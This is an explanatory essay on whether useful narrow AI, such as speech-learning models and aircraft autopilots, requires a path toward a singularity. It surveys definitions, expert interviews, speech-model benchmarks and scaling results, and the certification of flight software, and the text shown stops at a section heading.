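# Do useful narrow AI systems, such as language learners and autopilots, require a path toward a singularity?

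## What is being claimed, and what do the terms mean?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work otherwise requiring human intelligence, such as recognising speech, playing chess, steering a vehicle or writing a report. For most of the field's history, each system did one such job. In recent years, developers have also built models that do many. Some researchers expect later models to outdo people at nearly all mental work and to speed up their own development until nobody can understand or control the result. This outcome is called the singularity. The dispute examined here is over whether people who want good transcription and safe aircraft from ordinary, useful systems must also accept the singularity, or at least a path towards it.

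### The argument from useful tools

The argument that nobody has to accept a path toward a singularity to have useful narrow AI rests on two examples. One is a program that learns a language from recordings. Developers collect many hours of speech, and a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers (its parameters) to fit the patterns in the sound. The finished program then turns new speech into text. The other example is an autopilot that flies and lands an aircraft with very few failures.

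The strongest version of the argument starts from the claim that a system is useful when it does a particular job well enough. People can define "well enough" in advance, for example as a maximum number of wrong words per hundred or failures per flight hour. Engineers can meet that standard with a system that does nothing else, so the system doesn't need to be able to design software or form plans about the wider world. Once it meets the standard, people benefit even if nobody ever builds anything more intelligent. A society can therefore have that benefit without a singularity.

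So far this is only a claim about what can exist, and it is hard to dispute. Airliners could land themselves in the 1960s, half a century before anyone built a useful chatbot. Broader conclusions need premises that the two examples do not supply. For instance, the examples alone do not show that AI research as a whole does not tend towards superhuman machines, or that society could stop at tools and lose little.

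### From narrow AI to the singularity

Narrow AI is a system that engineers build and test for one task or a small family of tasks. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a modern chatbot, is a single trained model that handles many unrelated tasks, including some its makers did not plan for. The terms describe a system's breadth, not its skill; narrow chess programs have been far better than any human player for decades.

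Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work, but writers draw the line in different places. *Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024), a set of interviews with 17 AI safety experts, uses "human-level AI" to mean a system that does roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) describes general intelligence as the ability to do, in principle, anything a competent human can do, and adds that general systems form their own goals, which McLean's definition does not require. Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, preferred to ask when machines would do around 80 per cent of human jobs at least as well as people do. A machine could meet one of these definitions years before it met another. Some researchers reject the idea of a human level altogether.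 The AI researcher Pat Hayes objected that machines are superhuman in some respects and subhuman in others, and that nobody can measure intelligence on a single scale.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive work. The idea that machines might reach it by improving themselves comes mainly from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good expected this "intelligence explosion" to leave human intelligence far behind. In this process, now called recursive self-improvement, AI helps build better AI, which in turn makes further improvements, over many rounds. Good's short argument does not settle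 whether the gains would grow or shrink from round to round, which is a question for models of growth.

The word "singularity" had entered the discussion a little earlier, in 1958, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled talks with John von Neumann about technical progress. It seemed to them that this progress was approaching "some essential singularity" in human history, beyond which life as people knew it could not continue. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, tied the word to machine intelligence in a 1983 magazine article and then in a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*. In the essay, he predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards.

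Vinge's thirty-year forecast, made in 1993, pointed to 2023, but his more important contribution was to add a limit on foresight to the mechanism Good had described. He argued that once minds greater than human ones shape events, people can no longer extrapolate from the present. He thought novelists trying to write about the far future had already run into this limit. In 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil emphasized the speed of change instead, and expected the singularity around 2045. The term now usually means a supposed point at which self-improving AI makes change too fast for people to foresee or steer, a definition that draws on all of these ideas.

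A machine can join Good's chain of better and better machines only if it can design machines. The autopilot and the speech recogniser are persuasive examples because neither meets this condition. An autopilot doesn't design anything, and a speech recogniser only transcribes speech. Getting better at its job, for example by producing more accurate transcripts, doesn't bring either system closer to being able to design machines.

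A system need not be broad to satisfy the step that Good's reasoning depends on. A system that did only AI research would satisfy it, yet would be narrow in one plain sense, since it could not fly an aircraft or take dictation. The argument from useful tools holds for autopilots but may not hold for everything that someone might call narrow, so the word needs a careful definition.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

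People call a system narrow because it does one task, because it works in one domain, or because each new use of it takes a lot of human tuning. A system can easily meet one of the first two criteria without meeting the other. A speech recogniser has a single task, but the speech may be about surgery or football. Hospital software might read scans, draft letters and check prescriptions, which are several tasks in one domain.

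Kriuk proposes measuring machine intelligence by how much hyperparameter tuning a system needs. A hyperparameter is a setting, such as the number of layers in a network or the size of each learning step, that a person chooses and the training procedure does not learn from the data. Kriuk uses the term broadly enough to cover the choice of model, the preparation of the data and the method of evaluation, and estimates that a typical applied project involves at least fifty such decisions and sometimes several hundred. The measure has four stages. Narrow systems leave many settings to the user. Automated systems tune those settings with other algorithms, which have settings of their own. Adaptive systems have none and still perform competitively across diverse tasks, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk concedes that no system with zero hyperparameters exists.

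The three meanings sort familiar systems differently.

| System | One task? | One domain? | Much human tuning for each use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Nearly: a small family, such as holding a height, following a route and landing | Yes, flight | Yes: engineers set and test its control values for each type of aircraft |
| Speech recogniser | Yes, sound to text | No, people may talk about anything | Some: a new language or a specialist vocabulary often takes more recordings and more training |
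| Chatbot | No | No | Little for an ordinary user; a good deal on Kriuk's count |

Chatbots are harder to classify as narrow or general. Kriuk grants that large models have been very successful at covering many tasks, but points out that people still choose the prompt, the extra training for a particular use and the documents that the model retrieves: "The human has been moved, not removed." Such a model also cannot change its own structure. A network of 70 billion parameters stays that size even when a problem would suit a simple decision tree. Kriuk therefore regards large models as a broader kind of narrow intelligence, and expects scale alone to produce more of the same.

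This seems to stretch the word too far. If writing a prompt counts as tuning, so does giving instructions to a colleague, and nobody calls a colleague narrow for needing instructions. Kriuk also observes that a frontier model of 2026 takes far more people to build and operate than a narrow model of 2016 did. Although the total effort is greater, one chatbot has an enormous number of different uses, so the human effort per use is surely much smaller than if each use needed a separate system. The first column of the table is the most helpful for testing the argument from useful tools, because it separates the autopilot and the speech recogniser from the chatbot.

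Still, the tuning scale brings out a link between commercial incentives and general intelligence that the other two hide. A maker of autopilots would like to fit its product to a new aircraft with less engineering, and a transcription company would like to add a language without starting afresh. Both have commercial reasons to cut human tuning, and Kriuk holds that cutting it is the way from narrow to general intelligence, "the road itself". If Kriuk is right, a firm could move toward general intelligence without any interest in reaching it.

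### Dependence, tendency and adequacy

That possibility shows why the argument needs taking apart. It contains three questions, and they call for different kinds of evidence.

The question of dependence is whether useful narrow systems need progress towards superintelligence. Answering it involves looking at how engineers build such systems and show that they work. The question of tendency is whether building them pushes the world towards superintelligence anyway, through shared techniques, money, or customers' preference for agents over tool AI. An agent is AI that plans and takes many steps towards a goal with little human direction, while tool AI performs a set task on request. The evidence on tendency is about markets and research habits as much as software. The question of adequacy is whether narrow systems would be enough, which depends on what people hope to get from AI.

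Somebody can consistently say no to one of these and yes to another. Imagine an engineer who works on automatic landing. She sees no dependence, because she knows her system would go on landing aircraft if all other AI research stopped tomorrow. She believes in the tendency, because her employer wants the next version to talk to air traffic control and the one after that to replan the flight around a storm, and she thinks each addition brings the product closer to a general agent. On adequacy, she most wants AI to produce a treatment for her father's Parkinson's disease, and she doubts that any collection of single-purpose tools will find one. A colleague could agree with her about dependence but not about the other two, and the landing system's performance would not show which of them was right.

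Showing that narrow AI needs no singularity would not show that it is harmless. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that control can fail without any system that surpasses humans in every domain, since more limited systems become hard to control when people deploy them at sufficient scale or connect them to consequential decisions.

### Who has held such views

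Sceptical opinions of this general kind were common among AI researchers in the early 2010s, and Alexander Kruel, who wrote online as XiXiDu, collected many of them. From 2011 to 2013 he emailed a set of questions to about three dozen people, most of them researchers, and published their replies. He asked when machines would match humans at work such as science and programming, and how likely such a machine would be to modify itself into something vastly superhuman within hours, days or five years. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) lists the interviews and the questions.

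Hayes came closest to the argument from useful tools. He held that a self-driving car is not an artificial human, yet will probably drive far better than any human because it has neither human lapses of attention nor human reaction times. He thought that people did not need artificial humans and that actual AI work did not aim to build them. He also put the chance of runaway self-improvement at zero, arguing that a program that has learnt something is still the same program, better informed but no more intelligent. This describes the language learner well, since its designers fix its method of learning in advance, but it would not describe a program designed to invent methods of learning.

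Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona drew a similar lesson from sixty years of research, that "generality is hard, specialization is easy". He expected AI to assist scientists for a few more decades before anything like an autonomous AI scientist appeared. The computer scientist William Uther said that most of his colleagues were working on AI as a tool and had no interest in giving it motives. He thought AI would be worth having even if it never rose above the human level, because it could take over work that is dirty, dull or dangerous. Cohen's remark is mainly about how hard AGI is to reach, while Uther's addresses whether such systems would be adequate, though it establishes only that they are worth having.

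Michael Littman, then chair of computer science at Rutgers University, gave answers that are harder to classify. His group used robots to demonstrate its learning algorithms, and after every demonstration somebody asked whether this was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. Littman found the question loaded and thought it stopped all useful discussion. He told Kruel that people were "hypersensitive" to the risk because they did not understand what the systems were doing. He put the chance of human extinction from badly made AI at "epsilon", a mathematical term for an arbitrarily small quantity.

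Littman thought human-level AI was possible and not especially remote. He gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2050, 50 per cent by 2062 and 90 per cent by 2112. The 2050 date was partly a joke, taken from a trend line for algorithms that solve a well-known hard logic problem. He doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow. He put the chance of a rapid climb to massive superintelligence at essentially zero, and allowed 1 per cent for superhuman intelligence within five years if the human-level machine had a very fast internet connection. He argued that intelligence grows by trying things in the world and seeing what works, not by introspection, and that a simulation can suggest solutions but cannot properly evaluate them. An obvious reply is that a machine with its own blueprint, more memory than a person and direct access to code would begin with advantages that no human researcher has.

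Littman's last answer makes him harder to cite for either side. Asked for a milestone that would show human-level AI to be five years off, he described human intelligence as many layers of interacting subsystems, most of them hard to get right. He said that each one researchers get right will hardly improve the whole but "will take us a step closer". By his account, then, a learning robot may be a small step towards human-level AI, though he resisted the leap from there to Skynet.

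Other respondents disagreed with him about the leap. Nilsson gave a 90 per cent chance of superhuman intelligence within five years of machines' passing his employment test, though he put the chance of extinction from badly made AI during the century at only 0.01 per cent. Abram Demski, then a doctoral student at the University of Southern California, thought the answer depended on computing power. He put the chance of a massive gain within five years close to zero if the AI had a fixed amount, and at 90 per cent if it could copy itself or obtain more. Demski also shared the worry about tendency, saying that some of the danger would come from systems that began without autonomy and that their owners later extended into general planners to raise production quality, cash flow or clicks on advertisements.

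These replies cannot show what the field as a whole believed, because they come from people who chose to answer an informal email, and several of the people Kruel approached declined to speculate or would not let him publish their names. The replies are also old, and at least two respondents said what would change their minds. Hector Levesque, a Canadian researcher who rated the risks from AI as low, said he would expect human-level AI within five years of a machine reading with the comprehension of a ten-year-old. Cohen was "quite sure" that a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than humans within months at most, but he was reassured that machines were still far from such understanding. Current general-purpose models summarise law and explain thermodynamics, and Kriuk says they often do so about as well as a competent human generalist. People still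 argue over whether that amounts to understanding, but neither Levesque nor Cohen could now call the step distant.

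## Can a machine learn a language from audio, and what does it take?

In their 2016 O'Reilly article *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, Mike Loukides and Ben Lorica described one thing AI still lacked on the way to general intelligence, a machine that could "listen to recordings of humans for a year or two, and start speaking". They saw this as part of a wider problem. Most AI systems then learned from examples people had labelled, whereas a three-year-old recognises her parents without anybody tagging photographs of them. They quoted Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook and thought researchers had to solve learning without labels "before we can even think of getting to true AI".

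So ten years ago, one of the two examples in the argument from useful tools counted as a sign of general intelligence. But the narrow language learner turns speech into text, while Loukides and Lorica imagined a machine that talks. Transcribing, speaking and understanding are separate abilities. A court stenographer can transcribe testimony about organic chemistry without being able to add a sensible sentence to it, and a parrot can speak clearly without understanding a word. Machines have got much further with some of these abilities than with others.

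### How a model learns from sound alone

A digital recording is a list of numbers, often 16,000 per second, that represent air pressure over time. Speech recognisers traditionally learned from recordings paired with transcripts, which are expensive to make. Self-supervised learning avoids this expense because the right answers come from the recording itself. The training procedure hides parts of the recording, and the model predicts what is missing.

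The best-known method of this kind is wav2vec 2.0, which Facebook researchers published in 2020. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) still uses it and explains how it works. One network turns the sound into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), each covering 25 milliseconds, with a new one starting every 20 milliseconds. The training procedure then blanks out random stretches of the series. A second network, a transformer like those behind chatbots, predicts each blank from the surrounding sound. A third component rounds the original vectors to a limited set of codes, and the model has to pick the correct code for each blank from 101 candidates. The 100 wrong candidates come from other blanked-out moments in the same recording.

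For a single blank, the quantity that training reduces is

loss = −log [ exp(sim(c, q)) / Σ exp(sim(c, q′)) ]

Here c is the prediction, q is the correct code, q′ runs over all 101 candidates, and "sim" measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The loss falls when the prediction moves closer to the correct code and away from the others. Every candidate comes from the same recording, so the speaker's voice and room noise do little to distinguish them. The model does better by learning which speech sounds tend to occur together.

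HuBERT, which followed in 2021, has a different training target. A clustering program groups short slices of sound by similarity, and the model learns to predict each hidden slice's group. The researchers then cluster the model's internal vectors, which separate speech sounds better than the original features did, and train again on the new groups.

Groups like these can serve as an alphabet. After training, researchers assign every slice to one of a fixed number of clusters, often between 50 and 500, and may merge immediate repeats. A sentence becomes a string such as 17, 4, 211, 38. These units correspond only loosely to phonemes, the sounds that distinguish one word from another, as "b" and "p" do in "bat" and "pat". The unit for a given phoneme still varies with the sounds on either side of it, as Poli, Luthra and colleagues (2025) point out in *SpidR*, a paper on a newer method of the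 same family.

In 2021 Kushal Lakhotia and colleagues at Facebook put the pieces together in a system called Generative Spoken Language Modeling. Cuervo and Marxer (2024), in *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models*, describe its three parts, which developers train separately. A tokenizer converts sound into units. A language model learns to predict each unit from the ones before it, so that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

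P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Finally, a synthesiser called a vocoder turns the units back into sound. If a user plays the system a few seconds of speech, it continues with similar speech. It uses no transcripts, dictionaries or spellings at any stage, so it is the closest match to the machine Loukides and Lorica had in mind.

### Tests of sounds, words, grammar and meaning

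Babble can sound like speech, so researchers needed a way to check whether such a system had learned any language. The Zero Resource Speech Challenge, a series of competitions that began in 2015, provided one. "Zero resource" means no text and no dictionary, as *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (2022) explains. Earlier rounds dealt mostly with finding sounds and words. *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* (2021) asked entrants to build a whole language model that learned only from raw audio.

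Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues (2020) designed the tests in *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021*. Developers usually score a language model by how well it predicts the next token, but that score depends on how finely a system divides up the sound, so they cannot use it to compare systems that divide it differently. Nguyen and colleagues instead used simple comparisons that people can also make, and did not train the models on them.

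- **Sounds.** The test takes two recordings of one sound sequence, such as "apa", and one of a near neighbour, such as "aba". The model makes an error if its representation of an "apa" is closer to the "aba" than to the other "apa". In the harder version, the recordings come from different speakers.
- **Words.** The model should give a real word, such as "brick", a higher probability than an invented one, such as "blick". There are 20,000 test pairs, and the researchers matched them for syllable structure and for how common their sounds are, so that a preference for common sounds would not be enough.
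- **Grammar.** The model should give "dogs eat meat" a higher probability than "dogs eats meat". There are 63,000 such pairs.
- **Meaning.** People rate "abduct" and "kidnap" as similar and "abduct" and "tap" as dissimilar. The score is the correlation between such ratings and the closeness of the model's representations, multiplied by 100.

Nguyen and colleagues also built a baseline system. Its sound model learned from 6,000 hours of audiobooks and its language model from 960 hours. For comparison, they trained a text model on phonetic transcripts of the same 960 hours and tested RoBERTa, an existing text model trained on about 3,000 times as much text.

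| System | Sounds, across speakers (errors, %) | Words (% right) | Grammar (% right) | Meaning (correlation × 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Speech only | 8.4 | 75.5 | 56.2 | 5.2 |
| Phonetic transcripts of the same speech | – | 97.7 | 66.9 | 12.2 |
| RoBERTa | – | 96.3 | 82.1 | 33.2 |

The speech-only system could tell sounds apart and was fairly good at recognizing which sequences were words, but on grammar it did little better than chance. Even a model with perfect phonetic transcripts of the same audiobooks reached only 67 per cent. The speech-only system scored 26 points below RoBERTa on grammar, and about 11 of those points came from working with sound instead of transcripts. The other 15 came mainly from RoBERTa's far larger body of text, but also from its larger network and its use of word fragments instead of single phonemes.

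Some of the loss happened before the language model started learning. On a development set, the sound model confused sounds from different speakers 4.2 per cent of the time. Clustering, which rounded each slice off to one of 50 units, raised that to 8.3 per cent, and the language model had to learn from those units.

Better units have helped somewhat since then. Poli and colleagues compared their method with HuBERT, using the same recordings and the same type of language model. Accuracy on words that occurred in the training audiobooks rose from 73.7 to 82.5 per cent. The grammar score rose from 55.6 to 59.5 per cent, still well below that of the transcript-trained model of 2020. Training the sound model took 369 hours of processor time instead of 1,984, so researchers can try many more ideas for the same money.

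Even the modest scores have some theoretical interest. *Linguists should learn to love speech-based deep learning models* (2025) argues that speech-only models learn patterns of linguistic structure without the built-in symbolic categories, such as phonemes, that earlier modellers used. There is no longer serious doubt that such models learn something from sound, but it is an open question whether they would learn enough for practical use if they had more audio.

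### What more audio and computing power buy

Text models became fluent largely because developers made them bigger and trained them on more data. Cuervo and Marxer tested whether the same approach would work for speech. They trained more than 50 models, with between 20 million and 823 million parameters, on a collection of 160,000 hours of English audio. As with text, performance followed a power law, which means that scores rise roughly in proportion to computing power raised to a fixed exponent, until they near their ceiling.

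For grammar, the exponent was 0.066 for text models and 0.021 for speech models. Ten times the computing power therefore raises a text model's score by about 16 per cent of its value, and a speech model's by about 5 per cent. A speech model needs about 1,400 times the computing power (10 to the power of 0.066/0.021) to match the improvement a text model gets from a tenfold increase. The same calculation gives about 500 times for choosing the right ending to a story and about 36 times for staying on topic. Cuervo and Marxer summarise this as speech scaling "up to three orders of magnitude more slowly". The disadvantage grows with each further tenfold increase in computing power.

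These figures are rough. Cuervo and Marxer call their own extrapolation optimistic, since scores level off near their ceiling and the text models in the comparison were probably not the most efficient available. Ramapuram, Dhekane and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Properties of Continuous Diffusion Spoken Language Models*, suspect it is too pessimistic, because Cuervo and Marxer kept the same training settings at every scale, which usually understates how well large models can perform.

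Progress has been slow partly because speech takes a much longer sequence than text to represent the same words. Ramapuram and colleagues at Apple estimate that a second of conversation contains about three words, which a text model would represent with four tokens. Their representation of sound uses 80 frames for the same second, making the sequence 20 times as long. Voices and background noise also vary in ways unrelated to the words, and there is no spoken equivalent of Wikipedia.

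The gap between speech and text models remains when both learn from the same books. Poli and colleagues trained speech models on 600, 6,000 and 60,000 hours of audiobooks, and text models on the text of the same books. The text models scored higher and improved faster with more data, especially at recognising coherent stories. Speech models using the newer sound units beat those using HuBERT's by a steady margin at every data size, but did not improve any faster with more data.

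The most successful of Cuervo and Marxer's "speech-only" models also learned indirectly from text, though it received only audio. Its context window held only about a dozen spoken sentences, too few to follow the plot of an audiobook, so they had a speech synthesiser read aloud TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by text-based language models. This produced 72,000 hours of audio, almost half of their collection, and consistently improved scores on tests of meaning.

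Ramapuram and colleagues tried a diffusion model that does without discrete units. It starts from noise and removes it step by step, as many image generators do. The results improved predictably with scale, but the change did not fundamentally alter the trend. The researchers concluded that, with present computing budgets and supplies of recorded speech, further scaling is impractical without a better representation of speech, a better kind of model, or the addition of text.

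### How much speech an infant hears

Children are the usual evidence that learning a language doesn't require text, since they learn to talk before they can read. *Cognitive Science in the era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) estimates that by the age of four a child has been spoken to for between 700 and 4,000 hours, depending on the community, and has heard between 8 and 44 million words in that time. Deep Speech 2, a leading speech recogniser of the time, needed over 10,000 hours of transcribed speech and a few billion words of text. Loukides and Lorica allowed their machine a "year or two", which would be about 8,800 to 17,500 hours if the recordings played continuously.

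| Learner | Hours of speech | Played without a break |
|---|---|---|
| Child up to age four (speech addressed to the child) | 700–4,000 | 1 to 5½ months |
| Base versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT | 960 | 40 days |
| Cuervo and Marxer's speech language models | up to 160,000 | 18 years |
| Omnilingual ASR's sound model, for more than 1,600 languages | 4.3 million | 490 years |
| Apple's largest speech language model | tens of millions | more than 1,000 years |

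The 960-hour figure comes from *BabAR* (2026), a study of young children's pronunciation that tested several of these models. That is no more speech than a child hears, and it seems to be enough for learning to perceive sounds. *Toward a realistic model of speech processing in the brain* (2022) compared wav2vec 2.0 with brain scans of 412 people who had listened to about an hour of audiobooks. After training on only 600 hours of unlabelled speech, the model's internal representations resembled activity in the listeners' brains. Grammar and meaning are harder to learn from audio. Cuervo and Marxer's collection was 40 times the upper estimate for a child, but their best model chose the grammatical sentence only 61 per cent of the time.

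In one respect, a child has a harder task than a model trained on audiobooks. Audiobooks are clean recordings of adults reading carefully, whereas a child hears interrupted, overlapping talk and background noise such as television. *BabyHuBERT* (2025) notes that models trained on clean adult speech are less effective on recordings from children's surroundings, and its developers used 13,000 hours of such recordings instead.

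The child also has help besides the audio. She sees the dog when somebody says "dog", and if she asks for milk and gets juice, she can complain. *ZR-2021VG* (2021), a branch of the Zero Resource challenge, let systems learn from images or video along with the sound, but not by talking with anyone. Because a four-year-old has had both kinds of help, she proves that learning without text is possible, but not that learning from audio alone is.

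### Turning speech into text

Self-supervised learning has worked best in transcription. Nguyen and colleagues recount that wav2vec 2.0, after training on unlabelled speech, needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech and a separate language model to get fewer than 10 per cent of words wrong. It had already mostly learned to tell sounds apart, but it still needed the transcripts because recordings alone don't show that English speakers write the first sound of "ship" as "sh".

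Unsupervised speech recognition does not need even those ten minutes. Suppose a researcher has many hours of Finnish radio and a shelf of unrelated Finnish books. The wav2vec-U software, which Facebook researchers published in 2021, first cuts the audio into segments of roughly one phoneme each. A network called the generator assigns a phoneme to each segment. A pronunciation program converts sentences from the books to phonemes, and a second network learns to tell these from the generator's output. The generator adjusts until its output has the same common sounds, in the same common orders, as real Finnish, which is similar to breaking a simple cipher by counting letters.

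This procedure is unsupervised in the sense that no recording has a matching transcript, but it needs more than audio. It also uses books, which provide a large sample of correct Finnish, and a pronunciation program, which encodes how Finns read their letters. Many of the languages that most need speech technology have neither a large collection of text nor a pronunciation program.

Omnilingual ASR, which Meta released in November 2025, transcribes more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no speech recogniser had handled before. Keren and colleagues first trained a wav2vec 2.0 model with about 7 billion parameters on 4.3 million hours of unlabelled speech. They then added a decoder that writes out characters, and trained the combined model on more than 120,000 hours of transcribed recordings. For several hundred languages, they paid for new recordings of native speakers answering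 open questions, aiming for ten speakers per language and an hour from each.

The largest system got no more than one character in ten wrong in 1,237 of the 1,570 languages in one evaluation. This threshold is generous, because at a 10 per cent error rate, about four in ten five-letter words would contain a mistake if the errors fell at random. Such a transcript would be good enough for searching an archive but tiresome to read. Results depended heavily on the amount of transcribed audio. The average error was about 3 per cent of characters for languages with more than 50 hours, but 18 per cent for those with fewer than ten, and only 195 of those 546 languages met the threshold.

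Keren and colleagues also tested the system on 32 languages withheld from training. They gave it ten short recordings with transcripts in the language concerned, without changing its parameters. It got 14.4 per cent of characters wrong, compared with 26.3 per cent for their best system without examples. German was one of the withheld languages, and a version without examples transcribed "was kommt als nächstes" ("what comes next") as "vas komt als nekstes", which is passable German when read aloud. That version had recovered the sounds and lacked only the spelling, which it could get only from text.

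This system is narrow in the sense that it does one task, although its makers also adapted it to translate speech. A version with 300 million parameters can run on low-power devices. The largest version beat Whisper, OpenAI's widely used speech recogniser, in 65 of 81 languages. Whisper also specialises in speech, so the result does not show whether specialist models beat general-purpose ones.

### Speaking and understanding

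Machines can now produce sound that convincingly resembles a person talking. In the Apple experiments, most automatic measures of audio quality reached the level of real recordings with little computing power. Ramapuram and colleagues then built a model with 16 billion parameters and trained it on tens of millions of hours of conversation. It generates speech from several speakers in several languages, with emotion and natural intonation, but it does not stay coherent for long. It was also not strictly a speech-only model, because it relied on a component of Whisper, which was trained on speech paired with text.

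Ramapuram and colleagues put the linguistic proficiency of current speech-only models at the level of a three- or four-year-old, based on tests of words, grammar and meaning. This comparison probably overstates the models' ability. A four-year-old can say what she did at nursery and answer a question about it, and similar scores in choosing between two sentences do not show that a model could do either.

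The best of these tests for measuring understanding uses very short stories. A model receives the first four sentences and has to give the real fifth sentence a higher probability than a false one. In the easy version, the false ending comes from an unrelated story. In the hard version, it fits the topic but not the events, so the choice takes some common sense. In Cuervo and Marxer's comparison, people chose correctly 90 per cent of the time in the easy version and 80 per cent in the hard one. The best speech-only model scored 78 and 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so it could usually match an ending to the topic but was only slightly better than chance at choosing the one that fit the events. A text model with 6.9 billion parameters scored 97.5 and 76 per cent.

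Adding text especially helps with meaning. The same comparison includes two models from another team, both with 7 billion parameters and the same amount of training data. One learned from speech alone, while the other started as a text model and then learned from text and speech together. The mixed model scored 10 points higher on the easy stories and 6 points higher on the hard ones, but its grammar score was almost the same.

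Developers of conversational systems have turned to hybrids that combine speech with text. Poli and colleagues explain that researchers did this because speech-only models had little factual knowledge and reasoned poorly. *Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) still describes speech-only models' performance on linguistic content as limited, and adds text to their training for this reason. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (2026) compares a model that generates speech from speech alone with one that also generates text as it speaks, an "inner monologue" that guides what it says. Both models began as text models. General-purpose chatbots that take in speech directly and answer aloud also get most of their knowledge from text.

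Of the three abilities, narrow systems have clearly achieved only transcription. They can also produce the sound of fluent speech, but they cannot yet keep up a coherent conversation or reliably follow a five-sentence story. The argument from useful tools holds if its language learner is a transcriber, because a system that does nothing else can provide captions, dictation or a searchable archive of folk tales. Building the machine that Loukides and Lorica described currently requires starting from a model trained on an enormous amount of text, and such models are general-purpose. That machine therefore depends on breadth, but not on self-improvement or superintelligence. Even the dependence on breadth may not last, since Ramapuram and colleagues leave open the possibility that a better representation of speech would make text unnecessary.

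## Can software fly aircraft with a low enough failure rate, and how is that shown?

An autopilot has to meet a far stricter standard than a transcriber, because one wrong command near the ground can kill everyone on board, while a transcript with a few wrong words is still useful. Software has flown and landed airliners safely for decades, so narrow systems can evidently be good enough. Showing in advance that a particular system is good enough is much harder, and the methods engineers use to do this limit how freely they can change the software.

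### What the software does, and how much of it is learned

An autopilot is mostly a feedback controller. Many times a second, it compares a measurement, such as the aircraft's height, with the value the pilot selected, and moves the control surfaces to shrink the difference. A textbook version calculates

command = K₁ × error + K₂ × accumulated error + K₃ × rate of change of error

The first term responds to the present error, the second removes small errors that persist, and the third damps the motion so that the aircraft does not overshoot. Engineers choose the three constants for each type of aircraft, so the software does not learn them, and can calculate beforehand whether the aircraft will settle at the chosen height or swing around it. Automatic landing does not involve learning either. It adds a few stages in which the aircraft follows radio beams down to the runway, raises its nose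 at a set height and then steers along the centre line.

Garmin's Autoland does a similar job in small aircraft when the pilot cannot. A passenger can turn it on with a button, or it can turn itself on. It then picks an airport, flies there, broadcasts radio messages, lands and stops the engines. According to AVweb's opinion piece *Can A Computer Think Like A Pilot?*, Autoland needs only a trivial amount of processing power by AI standards. The piece also describes an earlier autonomous flight in a light aircraft as "just careful programming".

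Autoland was first used in a real emergency on 20 December 2025. FLYING's *Garmin Autoland Passes First Real World Test* recounts that the system activated automatically after a Beechcraft King Air B200, carrying two pilots and no passengers, lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet. It landed the aircraft safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said that the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control, according to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025). Both pilots were conscious, and they chose to leave the system engaged and monitor it because the flying conditions were complex. The aircraft flew on to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet the next day, according to Thurber's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025).

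The landing is very little statistical evidence that Autoland is reliable, because even a system that worked in only 5 per cent of emergencies would have a one in twenty chance of succeeding in its first. Blackhawk Aerospace, which had fitted Autoland to this 1984 aircraft ten months earlier, said the landing moved the technology from theoretical to proven, according to King Air Magazine. But confidence in Autoland has to rest on the evidence Garmin gathered for certification, years before the emergency.

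Collision avoidance relies less on rules that people wrote by hand. The older Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, uses logic that experts designed scenario by scenario. For its successor, the ACAS X family, developers instead write a model of an encounter. The model includes the positions and speeds of both aircraft, the probability of each movement in the next moment, and a cost for each outcome, which is enormous for a near-collision and small for an unnecessary alert. A computer then finds the advisory with the lowest expected cost in every situation:

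cost(s, a) = immediate cost of advisory a in situation s + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × lowest cost available from s′

The sum covers every possible next situation s′. The results go into a large lookup table that doesn't change in flight. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes this as machine learning, though people wrote the model and set the costs.

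Learned software has also flown a fighter. In August 2020, a program built for a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, won all five simulated dogfights against a skilled F-16 pilot. DARPA and the US Air Force then put learned programs into the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16. The programs were trained by reinforcement learning, in which software tries many actions, usually in simulation, and the training procedure makes those that score well more likely. They first flew the X-62A in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew it in practice dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots in the cockpit could switch the software off, but did not need to during the dogfights.

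| System | Where its behaviour comes from | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner autopilot and automatic landing | Control laws that engineers wrote | Routine airline service |
| Garmin Autoland | Rules and control laws that engineers wrote | Certified; first emergency landing in December 2025 |
| ACAS X tables | A computer's optimisation of a model that engineers wrote | Latest standards for collision avoidance |
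| Neural-network versions of ACAS X | Training on the tables | Research |
| X-62A programs | Trial and error, mostly in simulation | Test flights with safety pilots |

The excellent record of automatic flight therefore comes almost entirely from software that engineers designed by hand. It supports the claim that useful systems can be narrow, but provides little evidence about whether learned systems can be as reliable.

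### One failure in a billion hours

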